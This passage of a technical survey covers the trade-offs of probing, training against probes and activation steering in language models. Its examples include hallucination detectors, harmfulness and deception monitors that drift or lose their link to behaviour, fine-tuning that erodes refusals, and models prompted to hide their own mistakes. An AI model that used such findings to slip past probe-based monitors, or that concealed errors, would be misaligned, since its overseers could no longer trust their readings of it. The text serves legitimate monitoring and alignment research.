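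The known part may also contain information that its labels don't describe. The language modelling loss can change the estimates for the known concepts, so it can cause the same leakage as in image classifiers. The independence loss does little to prevent this, because it detects only linear relationships and, during the main run, updates only the unknown part. The measured dependence between the two parts rose sharply in the last third of that run. It fell to 1.55 after mid-training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

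## A language model trained to reveal its hallucinations to a probe

Guide Labs had no version of Steerling-8B without the concepts to compare it with. Researchers can more easily measure what a model loses by representing a concept if they take a finished model, strengthen that one concept, and compare the model before and after. Obeso and colleagues did this with the concept "this is made up".

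Chat models already carry information about this concept. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes training an extra output on a model to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, which tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters, reports that their activations are highly predictive of whether long answers are factual. The experiment therefore tried to make an existing concept easier to read.

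### Labels for each token

To collect examples, Obeso and colleagues asked several models questions that call for specific facts, such as names, dates, citations and details of court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial language model, picked out these entities in the answers, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as made up. Each token in an entity has that entity's label. They trained the probe for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 answers from five models.

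The linear probe takes its activations from 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At first, its training loss counts the error on every token, but in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually to a loss that uses only the highest score within each entity, which should be high if the entity is made up and low otherwise.

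### Letting the probe's loss change the model

The adapters in this experiment use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer multiplies its input by large matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones. *LILAC* (2026), which uses adapters to teach image generators new subjects, gives the formula:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. They can change the matrix's output along at most 16 directions.

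Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers before the probe. The probe's loss does nothing to discourage changes to the text the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

They tried two penalties: the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities, and the ordinary language modelling loss on the training text.

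KL penalties are also common when training rewards a model for its outputs. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives the best solution when correct outputs earn a reward of 1, others earn 0, and the penalty has weight β. This solution multiplies the original probability of every correct output by e^(1/β) and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, a model that was right 20% of the time would be right about 40% of the time. It still could not produce any output to which the original model gave zero probability.

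When reinforcement learning rewards a model for its outputs, the reward can rise only if the outputs change. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) accordingly describes a fixed reference model as forcing a trade-off between stability and the best possible result. A probe's loss, by contrast, depends only on activations, so training could in principle improve the probe's readings without changing any output.

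### What the model gave up

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC measures how well the probe distinguishes made-up entities from real ones in long answers. The researchers measured KL divergence per token on the original model's answers to 750 prompts from a general chat benchmark. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each version's answers with the original model's, so 50% means the two were equally good.

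| Version | AUC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, linear probe only | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8939 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Adapters, language modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
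| Adapters, language modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8880 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% |

Without a penalty, the adapters raised the AUC by 0.040 over the linear probe alone, but the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU and its win rate fell to about one in three. With a KL penalty at λ = 0.5, the AUC gain was 0.036, or 90% as large, and the shift in output probabilities shrank by 96%. The MMLU score returned to within 0.3 points of the original, a difference smaller than the standard error of each score. Most of the measured loss was therefore a side effect of training without a penalty.

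The two versions are not quite equal in strength, because the AUC is slightly lower with the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the AUC was the same as without a penalty, but the KL divergence was half as large and the model recovered 4.2 of the 7.5 points lost on MMLU. So at least half of the shift in outputs could be avoided without making the concept less readable. The win rate improved only at higher values of λ.

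The win rate of 52.8% is probably not a real improvement. At λ = 0.9999, where the penalty should keep the model almost identical to the original, the win rate was 46.3%, and its 90% interval excluded 50%. The intervals evidently understate the noise in these comparisons.

As λ rises, KL divergence falls and AUC declines slightly, which Obeso and colleagues describe as a smooth Pareto frontier. The curve shows what this procedure achieved, and the true frontier could be better. The remaining gap of 0.004 in AUC may come from the procedure or from ordinary variation between training runs. A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the cause, because a concept read out as a single number needs at most one of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

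Adapters also improved detection in the four other models tested. In Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, the AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.905. Most of these experiments used the language modelling penalty at λ = 0.01, a setting that made the smaller Llama model clearly worse. The main detection scores therefore probably come from models that had lost some general ability, but the results with the KL penalty suggest that developers could avoid most of this loss and detect hallucinations almost as well.

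### Penalties that work less predictably

A higher weight on the language modelling penalty did not reliably keep the model close to the original. When λ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, KL divergence increased from 0.050 to 0.061. Yet the win rate improved, and the MMLU score rose to 72.1%, the highest in the table. A model can evidently move away from the original without getting worse on such tests.

Obeso and colleagues attribute the larger shift to overfitting. The language modelling loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the training text, even if the original model spread its probability over several plausible tokens. More than half of the training answers came from other models, so the loss also pulls the model towards their writing style. The KL penalty instead keeps the model close to the original model's probabilities for all possible tokens. Marek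 and colleagues saw a similar difference between kinds of replay.

KL penalties do not always give such a smooth curve either. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a KL penalty on the first generated token, and raising the penalty's weight did not steadily reduce the divergence. Some kinds of training also preserve general knowledge without a penalty. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) used adapters to teach a model a new style of image. Changes in MMLU scores stayed within the noise under all five training objectives, including one without a penalty, and the KL penalty mainly helped the model learn the style better.

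### More cautious answers

Obeso and colleagues noticed that some lightly penalised models became more cautious in their answers. Asked about a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name. The version with adapters also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the answer. Asked for evidence on collagen and arthritis, the smaller model with adapters cited several studies, then wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. In a medical example, the answer contained better warnings about drugs and breastfeeding but left out the doses.

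These are selected examples, and the researchers call them anecdotal. They saw the change only when they attached the probe to the last layer. Strengthening the concept there may have affected the wording because that layer's activations feed directly into the output layer. The table's results come from probes at 95% depth, so extra caution probably does not explain the low win rates. A KL penalty would also discourage this kind of caution, because it penalises helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

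A developer can make the system more cautious by stopping an answer whenever the probe's score is too high. The researchers tried this on short factual questions, using adapters trained with a KL penalty at λ = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B was right on 50.4% of the questions it attempted, up from 27.9%. But it attempted only 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%. This loss comes from stopping answers that the probe wrongly flagged, and it would occur even if the adapters had not damaged the model's knowledge.

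### What the measurements could miss

The adapters add parameters, so the results do not show that the original 8 billion parameters could have represented the concept this clearly without losing something else. But the added parameters may matter little, since W₀ + BA has the same shape as W₀. A developer can merge the adapters into the original matrices and get a model of the original size, as long as rounding does not erase the small changes. The adapters also left the width of the layers unchanged, so the comparison tests the limit on dimensions more fairly than the limit on parameters.

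The probe's position probably limited what the model gave up. Only two layers follow the probe, so little of the model's computation depends on the activations that the probe's loss acts on directly. A probe in the middle of the model would change activations that another 16 layers use, and the model could give up more to make the concept more readable.

A KL divergence of 0.0046 is good evidence that the model kept most of what it needs to write ordinary answers. But this figure is an average, so it could be low even if the model's predictions changed a lot on a few tokens, and MMLU could miss the loss of a rare skill. The model could also write the same text as before even if other concepts had become harder to read from its activations. To detect that, researchers would have to compare probes for many other concepts before and after training.

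Errors in the labels make it less certain which concept the adapters strengthened. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In another test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of these errors and labelled all of those correctly, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities as made up.

Such false alarms limit the AUC that a good probe can reach. If 30% of the entities in an answer are really made up and the false alarms occur at random, a perfect detector of made-up entities would have an AUC of about 0.87, below the 0.89 that the adapters achieved. The labels may be more accurate for ordinary answers than for the test passages. If not, the probe must have partly learned to predict the labelling system's mistakes, for instance by responding to true facts that are hard to verify.

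### Later tests and alternatives

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested the released adapters and probe for Llama-3.1-8B on other kinds of text. Their score is 1 when a probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 when it does no better than chance. The probe with adapters averaged 0.38 on three datasets with very short answers and −0.02 on three with longer ones. Simple probes on the unchanged model, trained on different datasets from the ones in the test, scored 0.26 to 0.46 on the short answers and 0.03 to 0.12 on the longer ones.

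The adapters therefore gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar text, although their training set was more than five times as large. The test was demanding because it treated each answer as a single entity and because two of the three datasets with longer answers consist of summaries. Mistakes in summaries often contradict the source text, and Obeso and colleagues did not design their method for mistakes of that kind.

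*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment with deception. The author trained a linear probe on examples in which Llama-3.1-8B played a role that gave it a reason to lie, then fine-tuned the model, using adapters and a KL penalty, to make these lies easier for the probe to detect. Detection improved on new examples of the same kind but got worse on other kinds of deception. Lowering the adapters' rank from 64 to 32 helped, but the probe never fully recovered its original performance there. In earlier attempts without the KL penalty, the model soon stopped writing coherent text.

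This was a small project with one model, and a newly trained probe might have found the other kinds of deception in the changed activations. Still, the project shows that making one form of a concept clearer to a probe can make that probe worse at detecting related forms, a loss that MMLU and KL divergence would not measure.

Another option is to improve the probe instead of changing the model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear network on the activations of an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B model. On long answers, they report an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. If that is right, much of the extra information was already present in a form that a linear probe could not extract. But the paper gives exactly the same numbers for AUC and accuracy, which are different measures, so at least one set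 is probably wrong. The linear probe's score is also well above the 0.838 that Obeso and colleagues report for the same model. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* also keeps the weights fixed, but learns a vector that, when added to the activations, separates truthful from made-up answers more clearly.

A developer could also have the original model write the answers and use the model with adapters only to check them. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes detected made-up entities in other models' answers almost as well as in their own model's answers, with the AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Using a separate monitor takes more computation but doesn't affect the quality of the writing, so it avoids the trade-off in the table, which arises only when one model does both jobs.

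Some later work uses the same components to change a model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains adapters through a probe's scores, with a KL penalty, to reduce unwanted behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reuses many of the questions from the hallucination experiment, but rewards a model based on a probe's output on the model's corrections.

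## Language models rewarded for what a probe reads

In the hallucination experiment, adapters made a concept easier to read, and a KL penalty prevented most of the damage. Developers can also use a probe to change a model's behavior by rewarding the model when its activations look harmless or truthful.

The hallucination experiment favoured activations that kept made-up and real entities apart, whereas a reward for looking harmless always favours a lower probe score. A model can earn that reward by no longer writing harmful text, but the reward doesn't require harmful and harmless text to stay distinguishable. A fixed probe can also stop tracking its concept during training, so researchers have to test the model's behaviour separately.

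Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how a probe's score s can enter an ordinary reward r. The developer subtracts λs from the reward. The best solution under a KL penalty of weight β, described earlier for rewards of 1 and 0, then becomes

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^((r − λs)/β)

Suppose λ equals β and two answers earn the same r. If one answer's concept score is higher by 1, that answer becomes 2.7 times less likely relative to the other. A larger β shrinks this effect.

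### Toxic replies from a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with no safety training. They prompted it to reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not, and they fitted linear probes to predict these labels from the model's activations.

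One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones more strongly than the original model does. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The reply with the lowest probe score was the preferred one, and the reply with the highest was the rejected one. For comparison, the researchers also used the text classifier to choose the pairs. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

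| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of a new toxicity probe | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 | 37.2 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 | 37.0 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 | 36.9 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the language modelling loss, so lower is better. It was about the same in all three versions, and Wehner and Fritz concluded that general ability was intact. However, they did not test knowledge or reasoning.

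Toxicity was easier to read after training on the probes' choices than after training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to learn a probe's preferences, a model has to preserve the features the probe uses. But they trained each version only once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the drop from 23% to 14% amounts to nine replies.

The other method was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe's estimate of toxicity as a penalty:

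total loss = language modelling loss + λ × probability of toxicity

The aim was to let the model learn from the comments without becoming more toxic. The penalty helped only slightly, even when it was made much heavier. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. In another set of runs, which used ten probes in turn, the share was 40% without a penalty, 37% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 1,000. The penalty did little measurable harm, since perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed near 34 and new probes could still read toxicity with an AUC of at least 0.957.

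Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether DPO had removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the replies.

### Fixed and refitted harmfulness probes

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) started with chat models that complied with harmful requests, either because they had never learned to refuse or because a deliberate edit had removed their refusals. The researchers trained these models to lower a harmfulness probe's score, with a KL penalty. They either kept the probe frozen, refitted it repeatedly as the model changed, or trained a new one from scratch at every step.

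With a frozen probe, the models kept their general abilities, but their answers remained largely harmful. Refitting the probe in either way made the models comply with harmful requests much less often, but modestly reduced their general ability. Afterwards, a new linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives detailed figures for a comparison of the same three set-ups. At each step, the model answers a few harmful and harmless prompts, and training minimises

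average of max(0, 1 + z) over the answers' tokens + β × KL penalty

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. A token stops adding to the loss once its score reaches −1. The researchers applied the KL penalty only to ordinary instructions, so it did not directly hold back changes in how the model answered harmful requests.

The table shows the results with a single linear probe. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, measures how much real help the answers gave with 40 harmful requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last column gives the AUC of a fresh linear probe at the best layer.

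| Model and training | Harmfulness | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.73 | 56% | 39% | 45% | 0.88 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.88 |
| Refitted probe | 0.06 | 53% | 43% | 39% | 0.87 |
| New probe each step | 0.09 | 54% | 38% | 43% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, before | 0.76 | 61% | 50% | 58% | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe | 0.53 | 60% | 54% | 52% | 0.90 |
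| Refitted probe | 0.22 | 62% | 50% | 51% | 0.90 |
| New probe each step | 0.10 | 61% | 50% | 49% | 0.90 |

The loss of general ability is small partly because of how the researchers chose which version of each model to report. They took the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original average on the three ability tests. The GSM8K and IFEval scores are also imprecise, with a standard error of about five points, because each test used 100 questions. The drop in IFEval is the most consistent sign of lost ability, but in Llama it was almost as large with the frozen probe, which changed behaviour much less.

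The benchmarks also miss a change in the quality of the answers. The models trained with refitted probes rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many other answers to harmful prompts were broken or repetitive text, especially from the Mistral model. The probe's score rewards an absence of harm but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models refused at most 6% of harmless requests, so they had not become unwilling to answer in general.

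The same method made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest. The researchers tested the model with 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, while general ability stayed close to the original model's. The answers stayed coherent, and a fresh probe for dishonesty still had an AUC of at least 0.98. The honesty scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose which version of the model to report.

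### Rewards for correcting made-up claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter chat model, to correct its own hallucinations. One probe locates factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be made up. If the estimate is high enough, the model must keep, retract or correct the claim in a separate exchange. Two further probes then score its retractions and corrections. The researchers trained these two probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as Gemini.

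During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could increase its reward only by writing different text. The reward multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a correction could not get a high reward from the probe's score alone.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of these 58 points, only 10 came from changes in how the model wrote its answers, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without this insertion, the trained model reduced hallucinations by 31%. The original model did about as well when it had the same monitoring and inserted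 its corrections, so much of the benefit didn't depend on the reward.

The loss of general ability was small. Scores on nine of ten benchmarks changed by at most one point, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The full MMLU exam has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance if the researchers used all of them. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also provided the training labels and judged the hallucinations, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the results.

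With 256 attempts at each correction, choosing by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by the original model's own written ratings. The model's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good, but its ratings reflected that information poorly.

### Readable harmfulness without refusal

Training can widen the gap between what a probe can read and what a model does. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took eight models already trained to refuse harmful requests, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on harmless data such as general instructions, code and school mathematics. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

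Before the fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to every new version of the model. None of the training used the probes' scores. They took scores at the last token of the request and at the last token before the model's answer. At each position, they measured separation as the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median separation as a share of its original value.

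| Position | 54 versions that kept their refusals | 84 versions with weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the AUC was still at least 0.98, but the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The gap between them tended to be smaller in versions whose refusals had weakened more.

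The same pattern appeared among requests to a single model. On a scale where the original model averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the median just before the answer was 0.39 for requests that a fine-tuned model complied with and 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

Some of this change was unrelated to harm, since a probe for the length of the request also lost separation just before the answer, falling to 0.58 of its original value in the versions with weaker refusals and 0.72 in the others. The readings at the end of the request were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate from the start, and in the versions with weaker refusals they kept 0.84 of their separation at the end of the request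 and 0.46 just before the answer. Cao and colleagues make no claim about which of these readings, if any, the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

The weaker refusals look like a side effect of training. Limited model capacity is an unlikely explanation, because the probe could still read the concept and the 54 versions that kept their refusals were the same sizes as the others. The training data made much of the difference, since general instructions usually weakened refusals while mathematics and medical questions seldom did.

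*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar gap for unanswerable questions. After supervised fine-tuning, models became worse at saying "I don't know", although probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The paper reports the same kind of evidence after reinforcement learning, in models that had started giving the same verdict every time.

Good behaviour that a model learns from a probe can also be fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned four of its safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four became harmful again. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model's score hardly changed. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode the small changes their adapters had made.

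A developer could not have detected such differences in behaviour from a probe's accuracy. In the Llama models trained with a single linear probe, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.90 whether the harmfulness score was 0.53, 0.22 or 0.10. A model trained this way may lose the link between a concept and the model's actions, and a developer can detect that loss only by testing what the model does.

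## Language models steered along a concept direction

In the language model experiments described so far, developers trained the weights. Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. It is part of representation engineering, which reads and controls a model through its activations. Because steering involves no training, any loss must come from how the rest of the model responds to the altered activations.

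### Finding a direction and adding it

To find a concept's direction, researchers run the model on contrasting inputs and compare the activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. They wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions to a chat model. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other suppressed it. They combined these prompts with 20 questions and averaged the activations over the model's answers. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

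v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

While the model runs, its activations at a chosen layer become

h′ = h + r·v

where r sets the strength. A negative r suppresses the trait.

Steering adds the same vector, r·v, to every activation in a layer, which strengthens the concept on every input, relevant or not. It stores nothing new in the model. It also doesn't make the concept easier to read in that layer, because all of a linear probe's weighted sums shift by the same amount and the probe ranks examples exactly as before. It erases nothing there, since subtracting r·v restores the original activations, but the later layers receive activations unlike those in training.

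Adding a large concept vector to an activation can also weaken everything else the activation represents. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that recent language models rescale activations to a standard length before each step of computation. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation, the rescaling shrinks the original activation by 2% when the vector is a fifth as long, 7% when it is two fifths as long, and 29% when it is equally long.

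### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived bounds on what steering gains and loses. They measure the target behaviour by B, the probability of an answer that shows it minus the probability of one that doesn't. B therefore runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is its value without steering, then

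B(r) ≥ tanh(c·r + arctanh B₀)

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its output-layer score. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering raises the score of every desired answer, relative to every undesired one, by at least a fixed amount per unit of r. The log-odds then grow at least linearly with r, and tanh converts them back to B. The gain is nearly linear while B is far from its limits and levels off as B approaches 1. In their proof, the constant c is half the fixed amount, but the printed theorem omits the factor of one half.

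The loss concerns questions unrelated to the behaviour. Here they assume that steering changes the scores of the likeliest answers at random. If P₀ is the original probability of the right answer, then

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + b·r²)]

where b grows with the size of the random changes and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tight the bound is.

The square arises because small random changes nearly cancel out. They make some wrong answers more likely relative to the right one and others less likely. But raising a score by 1 multiplies an answer's odds by 2.72, while lowering it by 1 multiplies them by 0.37. The average is 1.54, so the wrong answers' odds rise by 54% on average. With changes half as large, the average is 1.13, a rise of 13%, which is about a quarter as much.

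This example treats both bounds as exact. It starts with B₀ = 0 and a question the model gets right 80% of the time, and uses c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1. The formulas then become tanh(0.5r) and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2(1 + 0.1r²)).

| Strength r | Target behaviour B | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

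Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raises B by 0.46 and lowers correctness by less than 0.02. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raises B by only 0.20 and lowers correctness by 0.13. Weak steering therefore loses much less correctness than strong steering for the same gain in B.

The theorem guarantees less than the table suggests. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, a was at most 0.5. With a = 0.5, the upper bound for this question starts at 0.89 and doesn't drop below the original 0.80 until r reaches about 3.2, so it doesn't prove that weaker steering does any harm. The bound also holds only with some probability, which is 80% if ten candidate answers matter.

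### Whether the shift acts like random noise

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on two versions of the open model Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version, which has no safety training, towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and the chat version the opposite way. At a strength of 2.5, B changed from negative to positive in each case, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU questions fell only modestly. Scores on a programming test were also highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

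To check for randomness, the researchers took the ten most likely answers to each MMLU question and measured how steering changed their scores relative to the correct answer's score. The changes followed a bell curve whose spread grew in proportion to r, by about 0.5 per unit in the chat version and 0.1 to 0.2 in the base version. This fits the assumption, at least for subjects such as medical genetics that have little to do with harm or racism. But they pooled the changes from many questions, so the bell curve doesn't show that the changes are independent within one question.

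A quadratic loss is not by itself evidence of random noise, because the shrinkage from rescaling also grows roughly with the square of the vector's length when the vector is short. That shrinkage would occur even if steering added no noise. The measured noise predicts values of √(2b) between 0.1 and 0.4, but the drop in MMLU scores fits values between 0.33 and 0.66, so noise may account for only part of the loss.

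The gain does not always level off as the theory predicts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and famous people. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour usually grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened, while the answers became steadily less coherent. The theory cannot describe this decline because in it every answer either shows the behaviour or does not, with no category for incoherent text. It also assumes that the change in the last layer is proportional to the steering strength r, which Wolf and colleagues observed only at small strengths.

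### Steering within a limit on lost ability

A developer can choose the steering strength by setting a limit on the loss. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this with contrastive activation addition, a standard method that uses the average difference between paired examples as its vector. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the layer where steering affected the behaviour most, then the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within a limit, and checked the result on new questions.

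| Allowed loss per test | Combinations with a usable strength | Settings that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour as intended and stay within the limit on all three ability tests. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the ability tests.

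Those models may have failed without losing more than a point, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the limit. For example, if steering changes 4% of a model's answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, its accuracy stays the same, but the interval extends a full point below zero. Raj notes that results at the 1-point limit may partly reflect this uncertainty.

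The 3-point limit did not prevent losses on measures it did not cover. At the settings chosen for this limit, accuracy on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop, but each used just 64 questions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and it rose most where the added vector was longest relative to the activations. Accuracy may fall more on mathematics because an answer takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, although Raj did not test this explanation.

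Multiple-choice tests can also misrepresent the gain. Raj asked a language model to rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. Steering changed the average sycophancy score as expected, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering down and 2.77 when steering up. For hallucination, however, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. In Llama 3.1, some steered answers never ended.

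### Honesty at different prices

How much ability a model loses also depends on which activations a developer changes and how far. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B in a system prompt to hide a mistake it had made, then steered it towards honesty. They found the direction by training a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, and they compared three ways of using it:

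- Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary, and moves them all to the same point far on the honest side.
- Mirror steering also changes only those tokens, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

The table gives results at the strengths the researchers chose for honesty. The first score is a language model's rating of answers about the hidden mistakes. MASK separately tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

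| Method | Honesty about mistakes (0–100) | Honesty on MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Target steering lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues explain that this model often places ordinary text that contains nothing dishonest on the dishonest side of the boundary. Target steering then moves that text to a point 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. Mirror steering hardly moves a token that lies just below the boundary, which helps explain why it did much less damage.

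Mirror steering was also weaker on the researchers' own honesty test, so part of its advantage there may come from changing the model less. MASK allows a fairer comparison because mirror and uniform steering scored within two points of each other on it. Mirror steering lost only about a quarter as much on MMLU. Most of the MMLU loss from uniform steering was therefore a side effect, since the same model could become almost as honest on MASK without it.

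The loss also varied with the concept and the model. Making Llama more compassionate with the same methods lowered its MMLU score by about 7 points under uniform steering, 4 under target steering and 0.1 under mirror steering. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering towards honesty preserved general ability.

### Good scores and broken text

A steered model can lose the ability to write coherently while its MMLU score barely changes. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". As they increased the steering strength, the text's coherence, as rated by a language model, collapsed, especially when they steered towards a persona. Even at strengths where the text was already incoherent, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the one that invents facts.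 Perplexity was also a poor warning sign, and scores on an instruction-following test declined only after coherence had.

Which tokens were steered may explain why MMLU scores fell so much further in the honesty experiment. Herbster and colleagues steered the tokens of both the question and the answer, while Izawa and colleagues steered only those of the answer. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, which leaves steering little opportunity to affect it. In a long answer, small disturbances can build up because each steered token becomes part of the input for the next one.

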